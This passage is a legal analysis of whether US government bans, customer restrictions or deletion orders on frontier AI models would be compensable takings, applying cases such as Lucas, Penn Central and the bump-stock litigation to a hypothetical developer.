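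Neither the Supreme Court nor the Federal Circuit appears to have decided whether a court may add such losses together. The usual wording of the three-factor test refers to the economic impact of "the regulation", in the singular. The Tahoe owners also alleged separately that each of several regulations was a taking.

Case law gives a little support for adding together the losses from successive restrictions. The majority in *Tahoe-Sierra* treated two consecutive moratoria as one period of 32 months. Rehnquist, dissenting, counted nearly six years, CBS News reported, because he included a later period when a court order kept the owners from building. In *City of Monterey v. Del Monte Dunes* (1999), the Supreme Court upheld a jury's award to a landowner after a city had repeatedly rejected its plans for the same site. The Court did not make the owner prove that any one refusal was a taking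 by itself, though it did not announce a rule about cumulative losses.

Fairness is a reason to add together the losses from closely related controls. Courts stop owners from dividing their property into small pieces to make a loss look total, and if losses were counted separately, the government could divide its restrictions to make a large loss look small. The argument is strongest when one agency restricts the same model several times under the same statute. It is much weaker when unrelated agencies pursue different aims, because a court has to assess each measure's authority and character separately.

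Adding losses on different assets can also weaken the company's claim. To combine restrictions on its models with an order to reserve its chips, the company would have to measure the loss against a unit that includes both, probably the whole business. The three orders above cost it $105 billion, which is 66% of the newest model's value but only 26% of the company's. The chip order would add $432 million, which the company could recover separately if that order is a physical taking. The company cannot include losses from a state disclosure law in a claim against the United States.

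Waiting to see how the restrictions accumulate is risky, because an owner generally has six years to bring a claim in the Court of Federal Claims, and the deadline for challenging the first order may pass before the government issues the last one. It is safer to plead that each order is a taking and, in the alternative, that their combined effect is a taking.

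## Permanent bans on deploying a model

A developer facing a permanent ban can win compensation without going through the three-factor test only under the total-loss rule, which treats a regulation as a taking if it leaves property with no value. The developer can argue that the rule applies if a court measures the loss against the banned model alone. The rule comes from a case about two beach lots, and courts disagree about whether it protects anything except land.

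### Two lots on the Isle of Palms

In 1986 David Lucas, a contractor, paid $975,000 for two lots about 300 feet from the beach on a barrier island near Charleston, South Carolina. The owners next door had already built houses, and Lucas planned to do the same. In 1988 the state, whose beaches were eroding, drew a line inland of both lots and banned habitable buildings on the seaward side. Lucas could still build a narrow wooden walkway or a small deck.

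Lucas accepted that the law was valid and asked only for payment. A trial judge found that the ban had made the lots "valueless" and awarded him $1,232,387.50. South Carolina's highest court reversed, because Lucas had not disputed the legislature's finding that new construction there would seriously harm the public.

In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), Justice Scalia wrote for five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices that an owner who must leave land economically idle for the common good has suffered a taking. He reasoned that, to the owner, losing every use of the land is much like losing the land, and that such losses are rare enough that government can pay for them and still function. He added that a rule that keeps land in its natural state may be a way for government to get a nature reserve without buying the land.

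Scalia held that preventing harm did not by itself excuse the state from paying. The same ban, he wrote, could be described as protecting the coast from damage or as giving the public an ecological preserve. If the legislature's description settled the matter, the only question would be "whether the legislature has a stupid staff". The state could avoid paying only by showing that existing property or nuisance law already barred Lucas from building. Scalia gave the example of a nuclear plant that turns out to sit on an earthquake fault, which the government can order removed without paying even if the land has no other productive use. He doubted that any such law barred houses on Lucas's lots, and when the case went back to South Carolina, the state court found none.

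Justice Blackmun, dissenting, thought the trial judge's finding that the lots were worthless was almost certainly wrong, because Lucas could still swim, camp or live in a trailer on them, keep other people off them, or sell them to a neighbour. Justice Souter would have dismissed the case because the finding was so doubtful. The majority accepted it because the state had not challenged it in time, but an AI developer can't count on the federal government to make the same mistake.

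Justice Stevens, also dissenting, called the rule arbitrary because an owner who loses 95% of a property's value may recover nothing, while one who loses 100% recovers its full value. Scalia admitted that this would sometimes happen, but replied that the first owner could still rely on the three-factor test. Stevens also warned that a state would now have to pay if it banned asbestos cigarettes or concealable firearms. This warning matters to AI developers because a banned model is much more like a banned product than like a vacant beach lot.

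### Land and other property

Scalia, writing for the majority, partly answered Stevens. He wrote that because states have traditionally controlled commerce closely, an owner of personal property (movable goods) should know that a new rule could wipe out its economic value, at least where the goods have no productive use except to be sold or made for sale.

Scalia cited *Andrus v. Allard*, which had upheld the ban on selling artefacts made with eagle feathers. Congress had feared that any legal trade would encourage poaching, because nobody could reliably tell old feathers from new ones. The Supreme Court noted that the traders did not have to surrender anything, and compared the ban to earlier laws that had left people holding alcohol they could no longer sell. But it said the traders had lost the "most profitable use" of the artefacts, which suggests it did not think they had lost every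 use.

Scalia's warning puts a developer in a difficult position. If the only productive use of a model is selling access to it, the warning seems to apply. If the model has other uses, such as helping to build its successor, the loss is not total. The developer's best reply is that it never sells the model, but keeps the weights and charges people to use them, much as a landlord rents out a building. The distinction is reasonable, although the states' close control of commerce covers rentals as well as sales.

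In *Horne*, the 2015 raisin case, the Supreme Court held that people do not expect the government to take their goods away, whatever they should expect from regulation. That helps an owner who has to hand goods over, but Scalia's warning remains an obstacle for an owner who keeps the goods but cannot use them.

Lower courts disagree about whether the total-loss rule in *Lucas* applies only to land. Judge Dyk (2014), in *A & D Auto Sales, Inc. v. United States*, noted that two other federal appeals courts had treated the rule as limited to land. One had written in 2007 that "it appears that Lucas protects real property only". The Federal Circuit had applied the rule's test to chickens and barges. Dyk left open whether the rule covers intangible property such as contracts, because neither side had briefed the question. The car dealers in that case eventually lost on other grounds, so the court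 never had to decide it.

Model weights are hard to place in this scheme. They are information, but every copy is also a file on a physical machine.

One argument for extending the rule to models is that the owner of a useless model has lost as much as the owner of a useless lot. However, Scalia's point about rarity does not apply well to models, because governments often ban products but seldom strip land of every use. Compensating owners for each ban would make safety regulation far more expensive. That seems a good reason for courts to be cautious about extending the rule, even though it leaves some owners with a heavy uncompensated loss.

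### The bump-stock litigation

The closest recent cases concern bump stocks, attachments that make a semi-automatic rifle fire much faster. In October 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas used them to kill 58 people. In December 2018 the federal firearms bureau, ATF, issued a rule classifying bump stocks as machine guns. Federal law already banned machine guns, except for some older ones, so owners had 90 days to destroy their bump stocks or hand them in before possession became a crime.

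Several owners destroyed their bump stocks and sued for compensation. The Court of Federal Claims dismissed their case in 2019. It reasoned that when the government condemns contraband, it acts under the police power, its general authority to protect the public, and does not have to pay. The Federal Circuit affirmed in 2021 for a different reason, holding that the owners had no property right to be free from a valid interpretation of the machine-gun ban. The Supreme Court declined to hear their appeal in 2022.

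Other owners had meanwhile challenged the rule itself, and in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) the Supreme Court struck it down, holding that bump stocks are not machine guns. The decision undermined the Federal Circuit's reason for rejecting the compensation claims, and the Court of Federal Claims reopened the case in September 2024.

On May 8, 2025, Judge Smith let the bump stock owners' claim for a physical taking proceed in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (Smith, 2025). The government argued that it had not seized anything. Smith answered that nobody had seized the raisins in *Horne* by force either, and that a formal demand backed by penalties was enough. The government also argued that the rule only explained what the law had always been. But ATF had written that the rule would "criminalize only future conduct", which implied that owners had broken no law by having bump stocks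 before. Less than a month later, the owner of three bump stocks won a similar ruling in *Lane v. United States* in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas. The government withdrew its police-power defence in both cases.

The second ruling in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*, on June 5, 2026, concerned Slide Fire, the company founded by the inventor of the modern bump stock. Slide Fire said it had destroyed more than 85,000 devices worth $350 to $1,200 each, or roughly $30 million to $102 million in total. It also said an ATF agent had told it that the bureau would not take the devices but would supervise their destruction. Judge Smith let the company pursue a claim for a physical taking of the devices. He also allowed an illegal exaction claim for the cost of destroying them, because every dollar Slide Fire spent on the work had saved the government a dollar.

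The part about patents matters more to AI developers. Smith held that the total-loss rule can apply to intangible property, and that Slide Fire had plausibly alleged a total loss of its patents because it could no longer make or sell what they covered. He reasoned that the Takings Clause protects land, goods and intangible property, and that the Federal Circuit had already applied the rule's test to goods as well as land.

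A developer would cite this ruling, but it has weaknesses. Smith did not discuss Scalia's warning about goods, or *Andrus*. He also had to explain how the rule took a patent. A patent lets its owner stop other people from making an invention, but it doesn't guarantee that the owner may make it. Slide Fire kept its right to stop competitors, although the right was worth little when nobody could lawfully make a bump stock. The government could likewise argue that the developer of a banned model can still exclude others, since the weights would remain secret. The developer has a better answer than Slide Fire because it owns and runs the weights themselves, so its claim need not rest only on a right to exclude others.

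The ruling does not bind other judges, and because it decides only a motion to dismiss, Slide Fire still has to prove what it lost. The government can appeal only after a final judgment, unless the courts allow an earlier appeal, as they did in *A & D*. It is unclear whether the government has asked for one.

The bump-stock rule was also unlawful, but an order against a model might be lawful. If Commerce banned a model under a valid reading of a statute older than the model, the government could use the Federal Circuit's 2021 reasoning to argue that the developer never had a right to be free of that statute. The developer could reply that the machine-gun law itself prohibits possession, whereas an export-control law mostly gives officials the power to impose restrictions later.

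A new act of Congress would be harder to defend if it banned a model that a company had already trained. Dyk wrote in *A & D* that a restriction enacted after the owner acquired the property cannot count as a limit built into the owner's title. The defence would be stronger for models trained after the act passed, because their developers would have built them knowing about the prohibition.

### What is left after four kinds of ban

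Whether the total-loss rule applies depends on what the owner can still do with the model, so the wording of a ban matters a great deal. The table compares four permanent bans on the example company's newest model, worth $160 billion, and assumes that a court measures the loss against that model alone. The values remaining after each ban are invented.

| What the order forbids or requires | Value left | Loss | Company's best argument |
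|---|---|---|---|
| Public release only | $60 billion | 62.5% | Three-factor test |
| All external use | $25 billion | 84.4% | Three-factor test |
| All use, including internal research | $1 billion | 99.4% | Total loss |
| Deletion of the weights | Nothing | 100% | Physical taking, then total loss |

A ban on public release would let the company keep selling the model to approved customers, such as banks and government agencies, so it might lose $100 billion and still have no claim under the total-loss rule. It would have to argue under the three-factor test that the loss was large enough to be a taking.

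A ban on all external use is a closer case, because the model would earn no revenue. But the company's engineers could still use it to write code, run experiments and produce training data for the next model, which is a beneficial use even though no customer pays for it. The government would look for the company's statements to investors about how much of its research the model did. The total-loss rule would also not cover an 84% loss, since the Supreme Court said in *Tahoe-Sierra* that the rule would not apply even to a 95% loss.

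A ban on all use would leave the company with a file it could store but not run. Someone might still pay $1 billion for it in the hope that a later administration would lift the ban, and the government would argue that this remaining value defeats the claim. The Federal Circuit rejected a similar argument in *Lost Tree*, where the denial of a permit to fill wetlands had reduced a parcel's value by the same 99.4%. The court found a total loss because the land's remaining value did not come from any economic use. On these facts, the company would have a good chance of proving total loss, but it would have more trouble persuading the court that the total-loss rule covers model weights.

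These results give the government a reason to allow some internal use of the model in any ban it drafts. An exception for research might barely weaken the ban and would make a total-loss claim much harder. A token exception, such as permission to run the model for an hour a month under federal supervision, would probably not be enough, since Lucas won even though he could still build a deck on his land.

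### Compulsory deletion

If the government ordered the company to erase every copy of its newest model, the company should first argue that the order was a physical taking. *Horne* covers goods, so this argument would avoid the dispute over whether the total-loss rule applies beyond land. Smith accepted the physical-taking argument for bump stocks in 2025. He also treated the physical and regulatory theories as two arguments for the same claim, so the company could plead total loss as an alternative.

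One of the government's two serious replies is that nobody would receive anything. The raisin growers had to give their crop to the government, whereas a deletion order would leave nothing for anyone to use. At least one federal court has held that a state's ban on bump stocks was not a taking. Smith's view seems better when an order requires destruction, because it makes little difference to an owner whether the government keeps the property or has it destroyed. But under Merrill's reading of "public use", the government would have a strong defence, since it would not be using the model as a resource.

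The government's other reply is that deletion does not destroy a physical thing, because the company would keep its working drives and lose only the information on them. Judge Taranto's narrow description of physical takings in the Ligado case would support this argument. The company could answer that an erased file is as completely destroyed as a crushed bump stock. No court appears to have decided the question.

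Courts have also excused governments from paying for some destruction because it was necessary. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court held that Virginia did not have to pay for diseased cedar trees that it ordered destroyed to protect nearby apple orchards. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Court denied compensation for oil facilities in Manila that the US Army had destroyed to keep advancing Japanese forces from using them. In a footnote to *Lucas*, Scalia treated actual necessity, such as stopping the spread of a fire, as a reason the government might not owe payment even for a total loss.

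An order to erase weights while a foreign intelligence service was copying them would closely resemble *Caltex*. If the company had already withdrawn the model and stored it offline, the resemblance would be much weaker, and the government would have to explain why offline storage was not enough.

If agents seized the only copies of a model as evidence instead of ordering deletion, the police power would probably protect the government from a takings claim at first, but not indefinitely. Fed Circuit Blog's *Opinion Summary Jenkins v. United States* (2023) describes a case about vehicles seized in a drug investigation. The Federal Circuit held that this protection ends once the government no longer needs the property for criminal proceedings.

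The company would not necessarily recover the full $160 billion for a deleted model. If it could lawfully train the same model again, a buyer would pay no more for the old weights than the cost of retraining and the delay. Suppose retraining costs $3 billion and takes four months of the model's one-year commercial life. If the model's value accrued evenly over that year, the delay would cost about $53 billion, for a total of roughly $56 billion. If the order also forbade retraining, the full $160 billion would be at stake.

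If the government banned all external use first and ordered deletion a few months later, it could argue that the deletion destroyed only the $25 billion of value that remained after the ban. The company would want to show that both orders were parts of a single plan, so that a court would value the model as of the day before the ban.

### Whether a dangerous model is a nuisance

If the company did prove a total loss, the government would argue that the model was a nuisance and that the company had never had a right to deploy it. Under *Lucas*, the government would have to identify existing principles of property or nuisance law that would have barred the use, and declaring the model dangerous would not be enough. Those principles come mostly from state law, which makes them harder to apply to a federal order covering customers in every state.

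Scalia listed what a court should consider:

- how much harm the use would cause to public resources or other people's property
- how valuable the use is to society, and whether it suits its location
- how easily the owner, the government or the neighbours could avoid the harm

If other owners in a similar position have long used their property in the same way, or are still allowed to, that usually suggests the law permitted the use. But changed circumstances or new knowledge can turn a lawful use into a nuisance. The government therefore wouldn't have to show that anyone knew a model was dangerous when the company trained it. In Scalia's nuclear example, the company presumably did not know about the earthquake fault when it built its plant.

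The June 2026 directive would have been a poor basis for this defence. It did not explain the danger. If Anthropic was right that rival models still on the market could do the same things, that would count heavily against calling Fable 5 a nuisance. The alleged danger also involved getting round the model's safeguards, which a developer might be able to strengthen without permanently withdrawing the model.

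For a stronger case, the government would need repeatable tests showing that the model could guide an unskilled person through attacking a power grid or making a dangerous pathogen. It would also need to show that comparable models could not do this, that better safeguards had failed, and that restricting access to vetted customers would still leave a serious risk. Even then, the harm would usually depend on someone else committing a crime. State courts have disagreed about whether makers of lawful products such as lead paint and opioids can be liable for public nuisance, and judges are traditionally reluctant to stop a nuisance that has not yet happened unless the harm is very likely.

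Justice Kennedy, who agreed with the result in *Lucas* but not all of its reasoning, thought nuisance law too narrow a basis for regulating "a complex and interdependent society". He would have asked whether the restriction went against the owner's reasonable expectations. His approach suits AI better, because judges developed nuisance law mostly around smoke, noise and flooding, and a novel danger may have no close precedent. But he wrote only for himself, and a trial court would have to apply the majority's narrower exception.

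Blackmun doubted that the exception would restrain judges much, because judges decide whether something is a nuisance by deciding whether it is harmful, as legislatures do. Scalia conceded that courts have some leeway but insisted that they must apply existing precedents in an objectively reasonable way. A judge who feared a model might still find a nuisance, but would have to explain which earlier cases supported that conclusion.

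Even a successful nuisance argument might not justify the whole ban. As Souter pointed out, nuisance law regulates conduct, and its remedies usually leave the owner with other reasonable uses of the property. Evidence that strangers could misuse the example company's model might support a ban on public release, but it would not show that the company's own engineers were creating a nuisance by running the model on a closed network. To ban internal research without paying compensation, the government would need separate evidence, perhaps that the model was likely to escape or be stolen.

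## Limits on commercial use and the three-factor test

An order that limits who may buy a model will rarely destroy all of the model's value, so the developer will usually have to rely on the three-factor test. Suppose the government permanently orders the example company to sell its newest model only to buyers on a federal list. The order resembles the ban on public release discussed above, but the list is slightly longer, and the model loses 60% of its $160 billion value.

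### The tower over Grand Central

Grand Central Terminal in Manhattan opened in 1913. Its builders put columns in the foundations to carry a 20-storey office tower, but the tower was never built. In August 1967 New York City made the station a landmark, so its owner, the Penn Central railway company, needed a city commission's approval to change the exterior. In January 1968 Penn Central leased the space above the station to a developer for 50 years. The developer promised $1 million a year during construction and at least $3 million a year afterwards, though Penn Central would lose up to $1 million a year in rent from displaced businesses.

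The architect Marcel Breuer drew up two plans. One put a 55-storey tower on the roof of the station. The other replaced part of the building, including the front on 42nd Street, with a 53-storey tower. Both apparently satisfied the zoning rules. The commission heard more than 80 witnesses over four days and rejected both. It had no fixed objection to additions, but thought that balancing the taller tower above such an ornate front was "nothing more than an aesthetic joke". Penn Central did not challenge the refusals or propose a smaller building. Instead, it sued, claiming that the city had taken its property, and lost six to three in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978).

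Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, admitted that the Court had never found a "set formula" for deciding when fairness requires the government to pay. Judges had to examine the facts of each case. He singled out the economic impact on the owner, the interference with "distinct investment-backed expectations" and the character of the government's action, but did not say how much weight each should carry.

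Brennan thought Penn Central could still do a lot with its property. The company could go on using the station as it had for 65 years, which he took to be its main expectation, and it did not dispute that the station could earn a reasonable return. The commission had refused only two very tall towers, and the company's lawyer conceded that it had not ruled out one of 20 storeys. The city also let Penn Central transfer its unused building rights to at least eight nearby plots, one or two of which suited new office buildings. Brennan said those rights might not have been full compensation for a taking, but they reduced the loss and so counted in deciding whether there was a taking. The city accepted that Penn Central could seek relief later if the station stopped being economically viable.

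The owner in Penn Central had not sought approval for a smaller tower, and the example company could face a similar problem. If it sues before asking the government to approve particular buyers, the government can argue that nobody yet knows how strict the list is. The company would do better to apply for a wide range of customers first and keep a record of the refusals.

### What the order costs

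Courts commonly compare the property's market value just before the restriction with its market value just after. Here the newest model's value falls from $160 billion to $64 billion. The $96 billion loss is 60% of the model's value, 32% of the value of all the company's models and 24% of the value of the whole company.

The model is worth $64 billion only if everyone expects the order to last. If a buyer thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the government will withdraw it immediately, the model is worth a quarter of $160 billion plus three-quarters of $64 billion, or $88 billion, and the loss shrinks to 45%. Officials who hint at an early withdrawal can therefore weaken the company's claim without giving anything up.

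No loss short of 100% guarantees the owner compensation. Brennan cited older decisions in which the Court had found no taking after losses of 75% and 87.5%. The Federal Circuit looks for "serious financial loss" but has refused to set a minimum percentage. In *Yancey* (1990), it ordered compensation for the owner of healthy breeding turkeys after a federal quarantine forced their sale for slaughter at a 77% loss.

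The same court's decisions on subsidised housing show how much the outcome depends on how the loss is measured. In the 1960s Congress offered developers cheap 40-year mortgages to build apartments for people of modest means. After 20 years the owners could pay off the loan, leave the programme and charge market rents. Congress later blocked the early repayments because it feared a shortage of cheap housing. Four owners sued and won in the Federal Circuit's *Cienega Gardens II v. United States* in 2003. Together they were earning $45,741 a year on a stake worth about $17.5 million, a return of roughly 0.3%. Safe bonds would have paid 8.5%, so the court put the loss at about 96%.

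Other owners then tried the same calculation and failed. In *Cienega Gardens v. US* (2007), seven Federal Circuit judges required the whole-property comparison described earlier, noting that the trial court's approach gave one owner $10.5 million for restrictions on a property worth $7 million.

The Federal Circuit's *CCA Associates v. United States* (2011) shows the effect of that change. Congress had kept CCA in the programme for an extra five years, which cost it more than $700,000. The loss was 81% by the old method and 18% by the new one. The court held that 18% was too little and, like the government, knew of no taking where the loss was below 50%.

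Judge Moore, who wrote the opinion, clearly disliked the rule she had to apply. She warned that it would "virtually eliminate all regulatory takings" if courts extended it to temporary restrictions on ordinary land, and said it was limited to the housing cases. A developer facing a short restriction should quote that passage. If the approved-buyer order lasted three months and the model earned its value evenly over 12 months, the company would lose 60% of three months' earnings, or $24 billion, which is only 15% of the model's lifetime value. The two methods give much the same answer when an order lasts as long as the model sells.

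Companies often prefer to cite lost profits, because those percentages are larger. Rose Acre Farms, an egg producer, tried this after federal officials traced salmonella outbreaks to some of its farms and restricted sales of their eggs. According to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *The Lost Profits Theory Isn't All It's Cracked Up To Be*, the company counted only the three affected farms out of its nine and calculated a 219% loss of profits. The center is an advocacy group that argued the government's side in the case.

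A profit can fall by more than 100% because it can turn into a loss. A business with sales of $100 and costs of $95 makes a profit of $5. If a restriction cuts its sales by $11 and its costs stay the same, it loses $6. Its profit has fallen by 220%, although its sales have fallen by only 11%. The same drop in sales produces a larger percentage fall in profit when the original margin is thinner.

The trial court ruled for Rose Acre, but the Federal Circuit sent the case back in *Rose Acre Farms, Inc. v. United States* (2004) because the trial judge had misapplied the test. On the second appeal, the Federal Circuit rejected the claim in *Rose Acre Farms, Inc. v. United States* (2009). The Constitutional Accountability Center's *Federal Circuit Puts People Before Profits In Reversing Huge Verdict* reports that the judges treated the loss as 10.6% and held that it "did not even approach" severe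 harm.

Ranked by size, the losses in these cases do not match the results very neatly:

| Property | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised apartments (*Cienega Gardens*, 2003) | 96% of annual return | Taking |
| Brickyard (*Hadacheck*, 1915) | 87.5% | No taking |
| Breeding turkeys (*Yancey*, 1990) | 77% | Taking |
| Land zoned for housing (*Euclid*, 1926) | 75% | No taking |
| Subsidised apartments (*CCA*, 2011) | 18% | No taking |
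| Eggs (*Rose Acre*, 2009) | 10.6% | No taking |

The example company therefore needs a court to measure its loss against the newest model alone. That 60% loss is smaller than the losses in the cases that owners won, but large enough for the other two factors to matter. If the court measured the loss against all the models or the whole company, the company could win only if the court found a taking at a percentage of loss where the court in *CCA* knew of no takings.

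The government will also argue that benefits to the developer reduce its loss. In the 2007 housing decision, the Federal Circuit distinguished two kinds of benefit. Easing a restriction on the owner's existing property counts in deciding whether there is a taking, while giving the owner different property in exchange affects only the amount of compensation. Permission to sell a version of the newest model with some abilities removed would probably count as easing a restriction. A $10 billion federal contract for an unrelated service looks more like an exchange.

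Under *CCA*, the government must prove what such benefits are worth and cannot rely on speculation. Judge Dyk disagreed with the rest of the panel and thought the owner must prove the net effect of the whole scheme, including its exceptions. That would place a heavy burden on a developer when the government keeps the approval criteria secret.

### What an investor could have foreseen

The expectations factor protects owners who invested in reliance on rules that did not include the restriction. The owner must actually have relied on those rules, and reasonably so. CCA failed on this factor too. It had invested partly for the right to leave the programme after 20 years, but the Federal Circuit compared its expectations with the industry's. Prospectuses for similar projects mainly promoted the tax benefits, and most valued the possible proceeds of leaving after 20 years at a nominal one dollar.

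A takings claim can depend on when the company made its investment. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* concerned secret data that Monsanto had sent to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. From 1972 to 1978 a statute promised to keep such data confidential, so the Supreme Court held that Monsanto could reasonably rely on secrecy for what it submitted in those years. It could not do so for data submitted before 1972, when it had no such promise, or after 1978, when it knew that a new law let the agency use and disclose the data.

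For companies without an explicit promise, the Federal Circuit set out three questions in *Appolo Fuels* (2004), a coal-mining case. Was the industry highly regulated? Did the owner know about the problem behind the regulation when it acquired the property? Could it have anticipated this kind of regulation, given the circumstances at the time?

AI was not a highly regulated industry before 2026, which helps developers. But frontier developers have warned for years that their products could be dangerous, and in May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the government might consider licensing the most capable models. A government lawyer could easily use that testimony to argue that developers should have expected regulation.

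Whether anyone could have anticipated an approved-buyer order is harder to say, because federal policy changed direction more than once:

| Date | Federal signal |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promise the White House to test models before release. |
| October 2023 | President Biden orders developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. |
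| January 2025 | Commerce publishes a rule restricting exports of the most capable models' secret weights. President Trump revokes Biden's 2023 order. |
| May 2025 | Commerce announces that it will rescind the rule on weights. |
| February 2026 | Defense Secretary Hegseth threatens to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. |
| June 2026 | Trump invites developers to cooperate voluntarily. Ten days later, Commerce issues the directive against Anthropic. |
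| August 2026 | The administration reportedly finalises its unpublished framework. |

A company that began training a model in late 2025 could reasonably have expected little regulation for a while, because the government had just abandoned both of its main controls. But the company also knew that two administrations had treated powerful models as a security matter, and that the Commerce Department believed it could control exports of model weights. By July 2026, no one in the industry could honestly claim to be surprised by a restriction on customers.

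Securities filings could become important evidence of what companies expected. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its significant risks, so the government would search Anthropic's 2026 filings for any warning about losing customers because of federal orders. After June 2026 such a warning would be hard to leave out. It would weaken Anthropic's claim most for models trained later, and much less for a model it had already built. Lawyers also list many remote risks in these filings, so a warning shows that the company had considered a danger, not that it expected it to happen.

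The date of investment also complicates the choice of unit. To show a 60% loss, the example company has to treat its newest model as separate property. But then the relevant investment is probably the money it spent on that model, perhaps after June 2026, when controls were easy to foresee. If it relies on the money investors put into the whole company years earlier, its expectations look more reasonable, but its loss falls to 24%. A court might let it combine the early date with the narrow unit, though the government would fairly object that the company was using one unit to measure its loss and another to date its investment.

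A company that invests after a rule exists does not automatically lose its takings claim. In *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a landowner who acquires property under an existing restriction can never challenge it. Under that argument, a government could shield any restriction from challenge by waiting for the property to change hands. The wait would be short for AI models, because companies replace them every year or so.

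### Whether anyone can foresee an unwritten rule

Developers can reasonably reply that a general risk of regulation is different from the control that arrived. The June 2 executive order and Commerce's opinions on cloud software had pointed away from such a control, and no developer could have read the June directive or the August framework before deciding what to build. A company that could build a model to satisfy a published standard has no way to plan for a list whose criteria officials keep secret.

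Some decisions support this. In 2003 the Federal Circuit rejected the idea that owners who entered a regulated housing programme were on notice of every possible change to it. In the Massachusetts tobacco case mentioned earlier, the judges acknowledged that the industry was heavily regulated but held that companies could still expect their ingredient lists to remain secret. However, the housing owners could point to a written right to repay that they had relied on, and the tobacco companies to established trade secret protection. A developer has only the absence of a rule and some official statements that no mandatory scheme was coming.

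The government's answer is strongest for limits on foreign sales. In *Chang v. United States* (1988), American petroleum engineers lost their contracts with a Libyan oil company when President Reagan imposed sanctions. The Federal Circuit held that the engineers should have foreseen the risk, because relations between the two countries were already bad and Congress has broad power over foreign commerce. That reasoning applies fairly well to a developer whose customers are in China, but poorly to one that sells to hospitals in Ohio.

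This factor is also somewhat circular. If expectations depend on what the government has said it might do, officials can reduce what they owe by issuing more warnings. Justice Kennedy acknowledged this problem in *Lucas* even as he argued for using expectations as the measure. The sensible way to limit it is to require warnings specific enough to plan around. A general warning that the government may act on AI should not be enough to defeat a claim over a secret customer list.

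### General rules and burdens on one company

Brennan wrote that, under the character factor, a court will find a taking more readily in a physical invasion than in a public programme adjusting "the benefits and burdens of economic life". A rule restricting every model above a published level of capability to vetted buyers would be such a programme. Each developer would lose customers, but so would its rivals, and all of them might gain if the rule prevented a disaster that turned the public against AI.

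An order against one company is harder to defend. Justice Rehnquist, dissenting in Penn Central, pointed out that New York had singled out about 400 of its more than one million buildings as landmarks. He argued that a homeowner in an ordinary zoning district accepts limits but benefits because the neighbours must accept them too, while the owner of an isolated landmark bears a cost of several million dollars and gets almost nothing in return.

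Brennan replied that many valid laws burden some owners much more than others. He wrote that New York was applying a comprehensive plan to hundreds of buildings, and that an owner could go to court if the commission acted arbitrarily. He distinguished this from singling out one plot for worse treatment than its neighbours. The example company could use that distinction. If three rivals sell equally capable models to anyone who pays, and only the example company has to use a federal list, the government will have trouble describing the order as part of a plan.

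The Federal Circuit went further in the 2003 housing case. The government argued that it had treated everyone in the programme alike. The judges thought that the owners should be compared with all taxpayers, who could have helped to pay for cheap housing, and that Congress had instead shifted the expense onto a few owners. They accepted that the purpose was legitimate, but said that this did not make the burden any fairer.

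Taken literally, that reasoning would help almost any regulated company, since rules for an industry nearly always burden the industry more than the public. Judge Dyk argued in *CCA* that the housing laws were a form of rent control, which courts have often upheld. The reasoning fits best where the government makes a private company provide a needed service below cost, and less well where the company's own product creates the danger being regulated.

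The poultry cases make a similar distinction. The turkeys in *Yancey* were healthy, and their owner lost money because of a disease elsewhere. By contrast, officials had traced illness to Rose Acre's farms, and the Federal Circuit held that the character of the egg rules strongly favoured the government. The equivalent evidence for an AI developer would be a test showing what its own model can do. Without such a test, a developer restricted because some future model might be dangerous would be more like the turkey farmer.

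Brennan suggested in 1978 that a restriction might be a taking if it was not reasonably necessary to a substantial public purpose. *Lingle* removed that question from takings claims, but a court may still ask what kind of harm the government was trying to prevent and whom it burdened. In practice the two inquiries are hard to keep separate, because a judge who thinks a restriction is pointless will find it easier to call the burden unfair.

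Who is on the list could matter more than how many are on it. Brennan noted that courts have often found takings where the government acquires resources for its own functions. If the list contained only federal agencies and their contractors, the order would begin to look like a way to reserve the model for government work. If the list admitted any bank or hospital with decent security, the order would look like safety regulation.

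### Deference on national security

The government would almost certainly defend the order as a national security measure, and owners have usually lost challenges to such measures when officials did not take possession of their property. During the Second World War, the government closed gold mines so that their skilled workers would move to mines producing more useful metals. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court found no taking because the government had not occupied or used the mines. The Court was reluctant to treat wartime regulation as a taking when war demanded strict control of nearly all resources.

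Takings claims arising from foreign policy have also failed. *Belk v. United States* (1988) concerned the Americans whom Iran held hostage from 1979 to 1981. To free them, the United States agreed to bar their lawsuits against Iran. The Federal Circuit held that this was not a taking, partly because the agreement was for the hostages' own benefit. An AI developer's situation differs because the government would not be restricting its sales for the developer's own benefit, though the developer might benefit from a safer world like everyone else.

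*Paradissiotis v. United States* (2002) is more worrying for developers. The Treasury had listed a businessman as acting for Libya, and the sanctions prevented him from exercising his stock options in an American oil company before they expired. The Federal Circuit denied him compensation, reasoning that valid measures serving substantial national security interests may damage contract rights, and that courts had not treated such damage as a compensable taking. A government lawyer would cite this reasoning against a developer whose contracts ended because its customers were not on a list of approved customers.

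*Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States* (1988) comes closest to a blanket exemption. With federal encouragement, private companies had spent more than $200 million on a plant to reprocess nuclear fuel. Later administrations stopped the project because they feared the spread of nuclear weapons. The Federal Circuit held that nobody has a protected right to use property in a way that endangers the public. If a court accepted that a frontier model was comparable to plutonium, the developer would lose its takings claim, regardless of how much it had invested or who had encouraged it.

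Still, a judge can defer to officials about a danger without excusing the government from payment. The judge may be in no position to second-guess an intelligence assessment that a model could help attack a power grid. That assessment supports the restriction, but it does not settle whether one company or all taxpayers should bear a $96 billion cost. *Lingle* is some help to the developer on this question, because if a company cannot win by showing that a measure is useless, the government should not win merely by showing that it is useful.

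The wartime seizures in *Pewee Coal* and *Kimball* also show that a security purpose is not a complete defence. But a developer challenging a restriction on use would be asking a court to find a taking despite that purpose, which judges have consistently avoided doing for such restrictions. It would probably need to show that the security purpose was weak, or that a rule that applied to everyone would have served it just as well.

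### The TikTok law

In April 2024 Congress required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok or see it banned in the United States. TikTok argued, among other things, that the law took its property. The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument under the total-loss rule in December 2024, finding that TikTok had not shown a total loss because the app could still be sold. The ruling leaves open how the three-factor test would apply to an app or a model.

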